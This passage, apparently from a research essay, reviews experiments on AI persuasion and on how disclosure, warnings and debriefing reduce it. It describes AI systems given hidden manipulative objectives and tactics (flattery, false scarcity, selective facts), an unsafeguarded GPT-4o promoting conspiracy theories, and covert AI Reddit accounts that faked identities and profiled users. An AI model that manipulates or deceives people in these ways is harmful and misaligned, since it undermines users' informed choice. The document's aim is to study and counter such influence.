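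Knowing that the adviser is an AI can even make people easier to influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were chatting with a person. Those who believed they were chatting with an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with a machine whose position they consider fixed.

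Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the message came from an AI. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite one study in which AI conversations were about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a person, and another in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

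An evaluator should therefore not count an AI label as disclosure of an influence, because the shopper can know she is talking to a chatbot and still think it has no reason to prefer one grinder.

### Warnings before a conversation

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specified position, persuade with facts and evidence, and conceal that it was trying to persuade. Attitudes in this group shifted by only 6.3 points. The estimated effect of the disclosure was in the same direction on all 60 policy issues. These participants were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and said they had argued back more. They also felt colder towards the chatbot, but not significantly angrier, which suggests that the disclosure did more than irritate them.

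A warning can reduce how much a chatbot changes users' attitudes, even if it doesn't name the chatbot's position. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans talked to an AI instructed to change their political views. The first was about housing policy, and the second covered 15 political questions. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models may present information selectively and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". Warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), and the general warning on its own reduced it by 46%.

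These percentages depend on how much of the change came from persuasion. Participants who saw no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's position, but the AI usually argued against whatever view a participant started with, so some of that movement may be regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 2 points, a warning that removed 4 points would have eliminated about 63% of the AI's real influence instead of 48%. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that only their comparison between warned and unwarned people is a clean estimate. A group that discussed something unrelated would have shown how much ratings change without persuasion.

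Warned participants' trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 compared with the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning targeted political persuasion without putting people off AI in general. But someone can still trust AI in general while rejecting a sound argument from a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning on a chatbot that gave balanced information, and they suggest studying how it affects beneficial persuasion.

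Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested something close to that. They had participants describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI then argued against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, it fell by 9.1 points. Neither this warning nor presenting the conversation as a debate detectably weakened the effect. Telling the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning reduced the drop to 3.8 points.

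Forewarning may matter less here because a good reason to doubt a conspiracy theory is still a good reason when the AI giving it wants to change someone's mind. But the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect of disclosure. Only 132 people knew the AI's goal, and the 95% credible interval for the difference runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. A loss of 6.1 points would be just over half of the effect, although Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of 97% or more that at least half of the effect remained.

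### Disclosures during a conversation

DISARM is a chat interface that discloses manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested it on 488 people who asked an AI for advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. The AI had a hidden objective harmful to them, such as nudging them towards risky investments, and could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and false scarcity. Each participant sent seven to ten messages.

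After the AI's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the phrase responsible, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and which hidden motive it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

Participants who did not see these disclosures moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the AI was promoting, while those who saw them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those who saw the disclosures also trusted the AI's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and were less inclined to act on its advice. But participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

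The 12-point difference is strong evidence that something about the interface protected people. The AI's behaviour may have contributed, because it had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. Someone who argued back because of the notice would have faced less pressure than someone who suspected nothing. A more persistent AI might have kept more of its influence despite the notice.

The 78% reduction is less certain than the 12-point difference. Smith and colleagues offered participants the topics on which they had agreed least with the target belief, so some of the shift in both groups may be regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 2 points in each group, the AI's influence would have been 13.3 points without disclosure and 1.3 with it, a 90% reduction. Smith and colleagues could have estimated the regression and subtracted it by adding a group that talked to a harmless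 AI. Showing DISARM to half of that group would also have tested whether the interface makes people distrust ordinary advice.

Even with the disclosures, many users did not visibly resist. About 40% of users' messages just continued the conversation, 28% disputed the content of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. Users who resisted less tended to move further towards the AI's position, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

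DISARM also had the advantage of reading the AI's own plan for each reply, which showed the tactic the AI intended to use. A product for the public would lack this advantage. Smith and colleagues had a separate AI model try to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its labels barely agreed with those of human readers. An evaluator working with the developer could get access to the plans, but a browser extension that monitors other companies' chatbots could not.

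The headset study by Wei and colleagues instead disclosed that the chatbot was receiving the user's heart rate and pupil size. Before the 24 participants knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it received these signals than when it did not. After an experimenter told them, the difference shrank to 0.33 points. The formula for the share of the effect that depends on users not knowing gives 77%, close to the DISARM result. However, everyone learned about the sensing halfway through the session, so the order of the conversations could have narrowed the gap even without disclosure.

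Across the whole study, participants' attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of the 46 without it. Wei and colleagues found no significant change in this difference after disclosure, although with 24 people they could have missed a substantial one. Learning about the sensing may have changed how persuasive people thought the chatbot was without changing how much it persuaded them. If so, an evaluator who used only the ratings would overestimate what disclosure achieves.

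### Suggestions that people write into their own text

An autocomplete tool proposes the next few words of the user's own text, which she can accept with a keystroke, whereas a chatbot's advice stays visibly separate from what she says. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned towards the assistant's position.

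*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who wrote with the biased assistant again moved towards its position, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

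Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some people the assistant's suggestions as ordinary text. Reading the suggestions influenced people less than writing with the assistant did, which suggests that part of the effect comes from putting the biased views into one's own writing. Someone who accepts half a sentence and finishes it herself may come to regard the whole argument as hers. A warning might then make her suspicious of the assistant's next suggestion, but not of the paragraph she has already written. That would explain why the warning failed, but the comparison with ordinary text does not test this explanation directly.

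### Why the results differ

The table compares the disclosures that researchers assigned at random in the AI experiments. The last column shows how much each disclosure reduced the average change in attitudes or beliefs. That change is not always a clean measure of the AI's influence.

| What people learned | When | What they were doing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | Before and during | Discussing a policy | None |
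| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Before | Discussing a policy | 50% |
| AI models can be prompted to persuade | Before | Discussing politics | 46% |
| ChatGPT leaned towards the other party | Before | Discussing an economic misconception | 23% to 28% |
| The AI would try to change their minds | Before | Discussing a conspiracy theory | 16%, possibly none |
| The AI's tactics and hidden motives | From the third reply | Asking for advice | 78% |
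| The writing assistant was biased | Before or after | Writing about a social issue | None detected |

A disclosure's effect seems to depend a lot on whether it tells people something new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested two disclosures with the same chatbot, and only the one about the chatbot's aim and instructions made a difference. General warnings can also tell people something new, since a user may know she is talking to an AI but not have considered that somebody could have told it to persuade her.

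It is less clear whether specific warnings work better than general ones. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. The difference was not significant, but their test statistic implies a margin of error of about 3 points, so either warning could be nearly twice as effective as the other. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings about bias towards the opposing party reduced persuasion more than a general statement about bias. But the general statement also said that AI companies try to correct the problem, which may have reassured people.

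The kind of argument the AI uses may matter too. The AI in the conspiracy experiment gave factual evidence, while the one in the DISARM study used tactics such as flattery, which lose much of their appeal once someone points them out. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also used facts and lost half of its influence. Perhaps people assume that a campaign will pick the facts that suit it, and trust those facts less on a disputed policy than on a question with a clear answer.

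DISARM disclosed the manipulation during the conversation, but it also interrupted people, taught them about the tactics, marked individual replies and explained the AI's motives. Its success can't be attributed to any one of these, including the timing. It also reminded participants repeatedly that the AI was manipulating them, and some may have reported little change because they thought that was the right answer. The AI Watchdog study, which tested both a briefing before the chat and warnings during it, was too small to establish which worked better.

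The autocomplete result could come from the act of writing, from a weak warning, or from the choice of issues. One experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same issue and biased arguments. Half would see the arguments in a chat and half as autocomplete suggestions, and a random half of each group would see the same warning. If the warning worked in the chat but not for autocomplete, the act of writing would be the likely reason.

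### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most of these experiments took place in a single session that researchers set up around a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) followed 3,160 people for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

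The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations.

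The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion, but the two treatments differed in much more than secrecy, so this doesn't show that persuasion works ten times better when people know about it. The hidden persuader had to wait for the user to bring up the policy, while the open one was limited to discussing it. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the hidden persuader's average shift of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among the users who discussed the policy, almost the same as the effect of the open conversation.

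To estimate a transparency counterfactual, an experiment must keep the persuasion the same and change only what people know. A fourth group in Kalla's study could do this by using the stealth chatbot after reading that it would argue against their view on the policy. A fifth group, given the same notice but an unmodified chatbot, would measure the effect of the notice alone. Because the effect on people who weren't told is so small, even thousands of participants might not be enough to tell how much of it depended on secrecy.

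The small effect is still useful evidence about political persuasion in everyday use, where people may seldom ask a chatbot about a given policy. But it is a poor guide to how much the grinder chatbot influences shoppers, because every shopper who opens that chatbot has come to ask about grinders.

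## Telling users afterwards and letting them choose again

After an AI system has influenced a user, an evaluator can tell her about the influence and ask whether she wants to keep the result. The shopper who bought the promoted grinder learns about the commission and what the chatbot left out, then chooses again. If she keeps the grinder, she may be happy with it, but she may also have misunderstood the explanation or be unable to disregard the chatbot's praise. The evaluator needs some way to distinguish these cases.

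### What debriefing is for

Psychologists debrief participants mainly to make up for having deceived them. Um quotes a list of four purposes: correcting false beliefs, relieving distress, justifying the deception, and letting people withdraw their data. The American Psychological Association's code requires researchers to explain any deception by the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data.

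Researchers have seldom checked whether debriefing achieves these purposes. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note that little research has tested whether it fully removes the effects of deception on people's beliefs and behavior. The evidence on distress is discouraging. In her dissertation, Miketta made some participants in a virtual ball-tossing game believe that the other players were excluding them. The type of debriefing that researchers considered most effective did not repair their mood, and the effects lasted for several hours. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (2024), which examines the same type, advises researchers to use only debriefings that have already proved effective and, even then, to check participants' well-being afterwards.

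### Turning a debriefing into a measurement

To measure what a debriefing changes, the evaluator records the shopper's purchase, tells her what the chatbot did, and lets her choose again. Shoppers who used the neutral chatbot go through the same steps for comparison. Both groups can read the same explanation of how some versions of the chatbot promote one grinder for a commission and which merits of the rival grinder they leave out. Only the last sentence, which identifies the version the shopper used, has to differ. A third group uses the slanted chatbot but reads about something unrelated before choosing again. The invented figures below show the share of each group that picks the promoted grinder.

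| Group | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted chatbot, then debriefing | 50% | 38% |
| Slanted chatbot, then unrelated text | 50% | 49% |
| Neutral chatbot, then debriefing | 20% | 18% |

The first group's purchases fell by 12 points, but the other two rows show that not all of this fall came from people rejecting the chatbot's influence. A few people change their choice when asked again, whatever they have read, and the debriefing puts a few people off the grinder even if nobody steered them towards it. The difference between the slanted and neutral groups was 30 points before the debriefing and 20 points after it, so a third of the chatbot's effect disappeared. The told effect has to be measured on shoppers who know about the commission before they chat, so the remaining 20 points do not measure it.

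The second choice works better if the evaluator shows both grinders again with neither selected, makes switching free, and delivers whichever one the shopper picks. If the evaluator instead asks, "Would you like to change your order?", keeping the original order is the default, and some shoppers will keep it to avoid any fuss. The evaluator should also count switches in each direction. A fall from 50% to 38% in the share choosing one grinder could mean that 12 shoppers in every 100 switched away from it, or that 20 switched away and 8 switched to it.

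*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* also let its book buyers choose again. A second choice measures whether users approve of the purchase, but not whether they approve of how the AI influenced them or of its aim.

### Beliefs that outlast the evidence for them

People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) demonstrated this in two experiments, with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. As Anderson, Lepper and Ross later described the task, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters then gave them false feedback that they had done well or badly.

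Some participants received a standard debriefing, which explained that the experimenters had assigned the feedback at random. But those who had "succeeded" still thought they were better at the task than those who had "failed". In the second experiment, observers who had watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the participants. Other participants received a "process" debriefing, which also explained that first impressions tend to persist and why. This generally eliminated their false beliefs about themselves.

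A common explanation is that people come up with reasons for a result and keep those reasons after learning that the result was false. A student who hears that she did well may remember that friends often confide in her, which is still true after she learns that her score was random. Similarly, the shopper may have decided that the promoted grinder would suit her small kitchen. Learning about the commission doesn't undermine that reason, even though she might never have thought of it if the chatbot had praised the other grinder. A process debriefing for shoppers would explain this and ask them to imagine that the chatbot had swapped its descriptions of the two grinders.

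Clayton, Porter and colleagues found a similar problem with political misinformation in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024). They repeated two earlier experiments, one on COVID-19 and one on elections, with 1,827 participants. One group saw misinformation and answered questions before the debriefing, a second saw misinformation and answered the same questions after it, and a third saw harmless content instead. Each person answered only once, so nobody felt pressure to be consistent with an earlier answer.

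Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who had seen the misinformation but not yet been debriefed than among people who had seen harmless content. It was still 8.4 points higher among people who had already received a standard debriefing. The 5.9-point difference between the debriefed and not-yet-debriefed groups was not statistically significant, and its margin of error is about 7 points, so the debriefing may have done nothing or may have removed most of the effect. The remaining 8.4 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The election misinformation had no clear effect on the whole sample, but among Republicans the debriefing failed on several measures.

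Standard debriefings worked more consistently against non-political myths, such as the belief that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Clayton and colleagues suggest that people have weaker prior beliefs about such things. This is mildly encouraging for the grinder study, since few shoppers have strong prior beliefs about grinders.

Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. Immediately after answering the first set of questions, participants read a detailed fact-check of the claim they had seen. They then had to click "I affirm" beside a statement that they knew the researchers had shown them false information and that the claim had no support. In two experiments with 4,772 people in total, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than 2 points on a 7-point scale, while a standard debriefing made no discernible difference. Debriefing people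 sooner probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because in an earlier experiment a prompt debriefing without the other changes worked only for Democrats.

The button makes these results harder to interpret. People who have just affirmed that a claim has no support may feel obliged to say so again a minute later, whatever they believe. Clayton and colleagues call for research into whether the change is sincere and lasts. In the grinder study, such a button could also pressure shoppers to return the grinder. Asking shoppers a factual question instead, such as who pays the commission, would check that they have understood without suggesting what to conclude.

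### Debriefings that worked

Greene and Murphy (2023) had more success in *Debriefing works*. They showed people invented news stories about COVID-19, including one claiming that the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had previously worked with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Afterwards, participants saw each fake story again with a correction specific to it. A week later, 1,547 of them answered further questions. The rate of false memories (claims to remember the invented events) had fallen from 12% to about 7%, and the average rating of how true the fake stories were had fallen from 29 to 21 out of 100.

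Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant because they did not want to leave anyone misinformed during the pandemic. They therefore had no undebriefed group to compare against, and some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting. They held back two of the four fake stories until the second session, and participants rated these as slightly more truthful than the ones they had already seen corrected (22 versus 19). This suggests that a week after the debriefing, earlier exposure no longer made the stories more believable. But 22% of participants still believed the app story after a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up.

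Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, studied whether false childhood memories can be removed. They first told 123 people that they had been lost in a shopping centre at the age of five, using details from a relative to make the false story convincing. After two interviews, 14% said they remembered the event, and another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it.

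The interviewer then said that one of the childhood events was invented, asked the participant to guess which, and explained how and why the researchers had made it up. Immediately afterwards, only 7% believed in the event, although 11% still said they remembered it. Three days later, 8% of the 101 people who replied believed in it and 6% said they remembered it. An investigator who had not met the participants sent this survey, so that they would feel less need to please their interviewer. The study again had no comparison group that went without a debriefing, but belief fell too quickly for forgetting to explain it.

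Most of those who still had a memory of being lost no longer believed it. Psychologists call these nonbelieved memories, and Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) produced them deliberately in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*. They showed 20 people doctored videos falsely suggesting that those people had performed simple actions, such as saluting. After a debriefing, belief in the fake actions fell from 5.9 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 8, which was about the level for actions that nobody had suggested. Memory ratings fell only from 5.8 to 3.7 and stayed clearly above those for the actions that nobody had suggested.

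Similarly, the shopper might accept that the chatbot's comparison was unfair and still think of the rival grinder as "the noisy one" whenever she sees it. The evaluator should therefore ask what she believes about each grinder and what impression she has of it, as well as which one she wants.

In the successful debriefings, researchers identified the false story and explained what was wrong with it, whereas standard debriefings are often vague. Greene and Murphy cite a review which found that fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported a specific debriefing. The subject probably matters too, since few people have a political stake in a false memory such as getting lost in a shop.

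### Testing the debriefing first

When users make the same choice again after a debriefing, the result is ambiguous. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, for example, found that telling people about a writing assistant's bias after they had used it did not reduce the shift in their views. Those people may have stood by their new opinions after learning of the bias, or the debriefing may have been too weak to change them.

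An evaluator can find out how strong a debriefing is by trying it on an influence that nobody has any reason to keep. The feedback that Ross and colleagues gave was of this kind, because a random score is no evidence of ability. A shopping version could have the chatbot tell each shopper how well the promoted grinder "matches" her tastes, with a random half seeing a score of 95% and the rest a score of 60%. Suppose 45% of the first half choose the grinder and 25% of the second. The evaluator then explains that the scores were random and offers the choice again. The possible results, again invented, are:

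| Second choice after a high score | Second choice after a low score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 28% | Too weak: a worthless score still affects purchases |
| 35% | 35% | Strong enough for this influence |
| 27% | 41% | Too strong: shoppers are overcorrecting |

If a debriefing gives the first result, the evaluator should improve it before using it to study the commission. They could add the missing facts, explain how first impressions persist, or have someone talk the shopper through the debriefing. The third result is also a problem, because a debriefing that makes people reject whatever the chatbot recommended would make welcome influence look unwanted.

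A debriefing that passes this test may not work on the slanted chatbot's influence, because a shopper can discard a number more easily than a warm description to which she has already added her own reasons. But it is much more plausible that shoppers endorse the purchase if the debriefing has passed, they have shown that they understand it, and most of them still want the promoted grinder.

### Correcting one AI with another

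*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used a much more thorough debriefing than most studies. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

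Everyone whom the AI had encouraged to believe a theory then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second experiment, with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, ending 3.2 points below the start. The corrections also worked in a later experiment with newer models.

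This is good evidence that people can quickly abandon a belief that an AI has just given them. It is less clear whether the correction lasts, because participants gave their final rating straight after it. Costello and colleagues write that the correction "more than undid" the first conversation, since people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the outset. But the starting point may be the wrong comparison, because the corrective AI argued against the theory, and in the same experiment a single conversation of that kind lowered belief by 12.1 points among people who had not been misled. The misled group ended only 5.8 points below their starting point, so about 6 points of the original influence may have survived. The same calculation for the second experiment gives nearly 10 points. These figures are rough because the two kinds of conversation were not identical. A group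 that had the corrective conversation after an unrelated chat would give a better comparison.

A persuasive correction is a poor test of whether a user endorses her original choice. If a shopper returns a grinder after a second chatbot has argued at length against the first one's recommendation, she may just be following the last chatbot she spoke to. The evaluator's aim is to give her the facts she lacked and then let her choose again without further argument.

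Rebutting false claims would not help the shopper much anyway, because everything the grinder chatbot told her was true. In another of Costello and colleagues' experiments, an AI told to use only accurate arguments still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Debriefing someone after this kind of influence means telling them what the AI left out.

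### Objecting to the effect and keeping the text

Users may also keep something because they like it for other reasons. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the United Kingdom to write paragraphs about political issues. For each issue, an AI then wrote another version based on the writer's paragraph, notes or rating of the issue. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then said which of the two they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

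They chose the AI's version 63% of the time and edited it 23% of the time. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs an AI had helped to write, thought the AI versions made the writers seem more extreme, more confident and better informed. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers how they felt about such effects in general, most welcomed seeming clearer or better informed, but most objected to seeming more politically extreme, which scored an average of 35 out of 100 for acceptability.

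A follow-up experiment with 669 new writers tested whether people prefer the AI's writing because they do not know about these effects. Some writers had to acknowledge a notice before they edited the text and again before they chose. One such notice warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on the editing or the choice. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the effects probably does not explain the preference.

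The notices described only what AI tends to do, though, so a writer could believe the notice and still think her own paragraph was an exception, especially if she had just read it and found nothing wrong. Writers also saw the notices before choosing, so the experiment did not measure whether they would change their minds afterwards. An evaluator could measure this by showing each writer how readers had rated her two paragraphs and then letting her choose again. She might learn, for example, that readers took her for a moderate in one version and a hardliner in the other, which she could not learn from a general notice.

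A third experiment suggests that many writers would keep the AI's version even then. Röttger and colleagues built a system that generated several versions and selected the one it predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the increase in apparent extremity by 55%, but made the writers seem less clear and confident, and the share who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. People may well accept an effect they dislike because it comes with others they want, so an evaluator would need to record both whether users object to the effect and whether they keep the text.

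### Revealing the system in stages

A debriefing usually discloses everything at once, which makes it hard to know what the user had already worked out. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, disclosed information gradually instead. Over about a month, 22 people chatted with "Day", a companion chatbot with a hidden conversational strategy. Day sometimes had instructions to pursue a subject in depth even when the user tried to change it, and at other times to get "bored" and jump between subjects. It also kept a psychological profile of each user and set goals for the next conversation, such as exploring the roots of someone's guilt. Participants knew that Day was an AI but didn't know about its strategies or goals.

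Each participant then had a 40-minute interview in three stages:

1. The participant reread her own conversations, marked anything notable and explained why. The interviewer revealed nothing about how Day worked.
2. She read extracts from other people's conversations with Day, which often led her to recognise patterns in its behaviour.
3. She saw Day's profile of her, its advice to itself on how to talk to her, the memories it had stored and its goals.

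Half the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. But some wrongly thought that Day had learned not to pry, when it was following instructions to avoid depth with everyone. After the reveal, 11 of the 22 looked more critically at moments when they had thought Day was adapting to them.

Their opinions of the strategy varied widely. One participant was glad that it had saved him from "talking to a wet blanket", though he said he would rather not know how it worked. Another said that Day now seemed "the mastermind of our conversation". A third thought the goals were as irrelevant as the workings of a vacuum cleaner. Twelve wanted to set limits, for example by telling Day not to dig so deep when they were tired. This request is more informative than an approval rating because it shows which part of the influence users would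 change and when.

The interviews show what kinds of reactions to expect, but they can't show how common each one is, because the sample was only 22 people recruited through personal contacts. The researchers had also built Day, which may have made participants more polite about it. No comparison group reread its conversations without the reveal, so some of the second thoughts may have come from rereading alone. Participants also had little at stake, because they could say which strategy they would prefer in future but did not have to live with their choice.

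An evaluator could adapt the three stages to the grinder chatbot. The shopper would first reread her own chat, then read a chat in which the neutral chatbot answered the same question, and finally see the retailer's instructions. Letting her change her purchase after each stage would show whether the comparison with the neutral chatbot was enough to change her mind, or whether she also had to learn about the commission. The repeated offers might wear her down, so a separate group should receive only the final offer.

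### Withdrawing data

Participants can also object by withdrawing their data. In Greene, Ryan and colleagues' false-memory study, everyone had a chance to do so after the debriefing, and those who answered the follow-up survey had a second chance. None of the 123 participants withdrew their data, which suggests that fewer than about 2.5% of similar people would.

If few participants withdraw their data, probably few felt seriously wronged, but they may still have disapproved of the deception. Leaving data in a study takes no effort, while withdrawing it means disappointing an interviewer who has just explained why the research matters. Withdrawal also doesn't undo the influence. A shopper who thinks the chatbot manipulated her may want her data to stay in so that somebody finds out.

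The option to delete data is more informative if participants have to choose between "use my data" and "delete my data", with neither selected in advance, where the researcher can't see them. The evaluator should compare the deletion rate among people who used the slanted chatbot with the rate among those who used the neutral one, since some people will delete their data from any study.

Withdrawals can also distort the other results, because the people who object most are the most likely to withdraw. Suppose 40 of 400 shoppers withdraw, and 216 of the remaining 360 approve of the chatbot's methods. The approval rate among those who remain is 60%, but if all 40 who withdrew disapprove, the rate among all 400 is 54%. The evaluator has to respect the withdrawals, but can still report how many there were and how much they could have changed the results.

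### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Unlike the participants in these studies, the people in a University of Zurich experiment did not know they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments. Some of the AI accounts claimed personal experience they could not have had, posing for example as a rape survivor and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Members award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view, and a draft paper reported that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six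 times as often as people's comments did.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Many members responded angrily. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish.

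These reactions came from moderators, a company lawyer, outside academics and members who chose to comment. Some of those members may have argued with the AI accounts, but nobody appears to have systematically asked the people whose minds the AI had changed. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, so we can't tell from the replies what share of members objected. Someone who had given an AI account a delta and was embarrassed or didn't care would probably have said nothing.

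The outcry is still strong evidence that many people found the process unacceptable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone wanted their old opinion back. A member could be furious about the fake rape survivor and still think the account had made a good point. Another might have changed her mind mainly because she trusted the account's personal experience, and would have lost her reason for the new opinion when she learned it was invented.

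The forum would have suited a second-choice study unusually well, because each delta was a public record that someone's view had changed. The researchers could have written privately to everyone who awarded one to an AI account, shown them the exchange, explained who had really written the account's comments and how, and asked what they now thought about the issue and whether they would still award the delta. Some people change their minds back within a few months anyway, so the researchers would also have needed to ask the same questions of members who awarded deltas to human commenters. They should also have reported how many people did not reply, since those who felt most betrayed might have wanted nothing more to do with the study.

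## What answers given afterwards cannot show

After a debriefing, the shopper might say that the chatbot's praise made no difference to her, that she chose the grinder because it is quiet, and that she is happy with it. She can be sincere and still be wrong about what influenced her. She may also say she is happy partly because the chatbot influenced her, because she wants to have chosen well, or because she is being polite to the researcher. These errors add to the problems of suspicions that people don't admit and beliefs that outlast a correction, and they don't all need the same safeguards.

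### Reasons that people cannot observe

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgements. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

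People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had not read it made similar predictions about its effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. So the shopper would probably deny that the order of the chatbot's list affected her, because that seems an implausible reason to buy a grinder.

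The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that some participants may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish. In a 2014 review of such claims, Newell and Shanks doubt that position was the real cause. People may have inspected the stockings from left to right and favoured the pair they saw last, in which case position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptical readings of the study rest on a mistaken view of what introspection should be expected to reveal.

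More recent experiments found much better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent. People then said how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. When people chose between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

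Other participants saw all of a person's choices and could earn money by working out the weights behind them. They did worse than the person herself, so people were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

However, these participants knew in advance that they should pay attention to how they chose, and nobody was trying to steer them. They also reported what they had given weight to, which is different from knowing why. The shopper may be right that she chose the grinder because it was quiet, but not realise that she started caring about noise only when the chatbot mentioned it.

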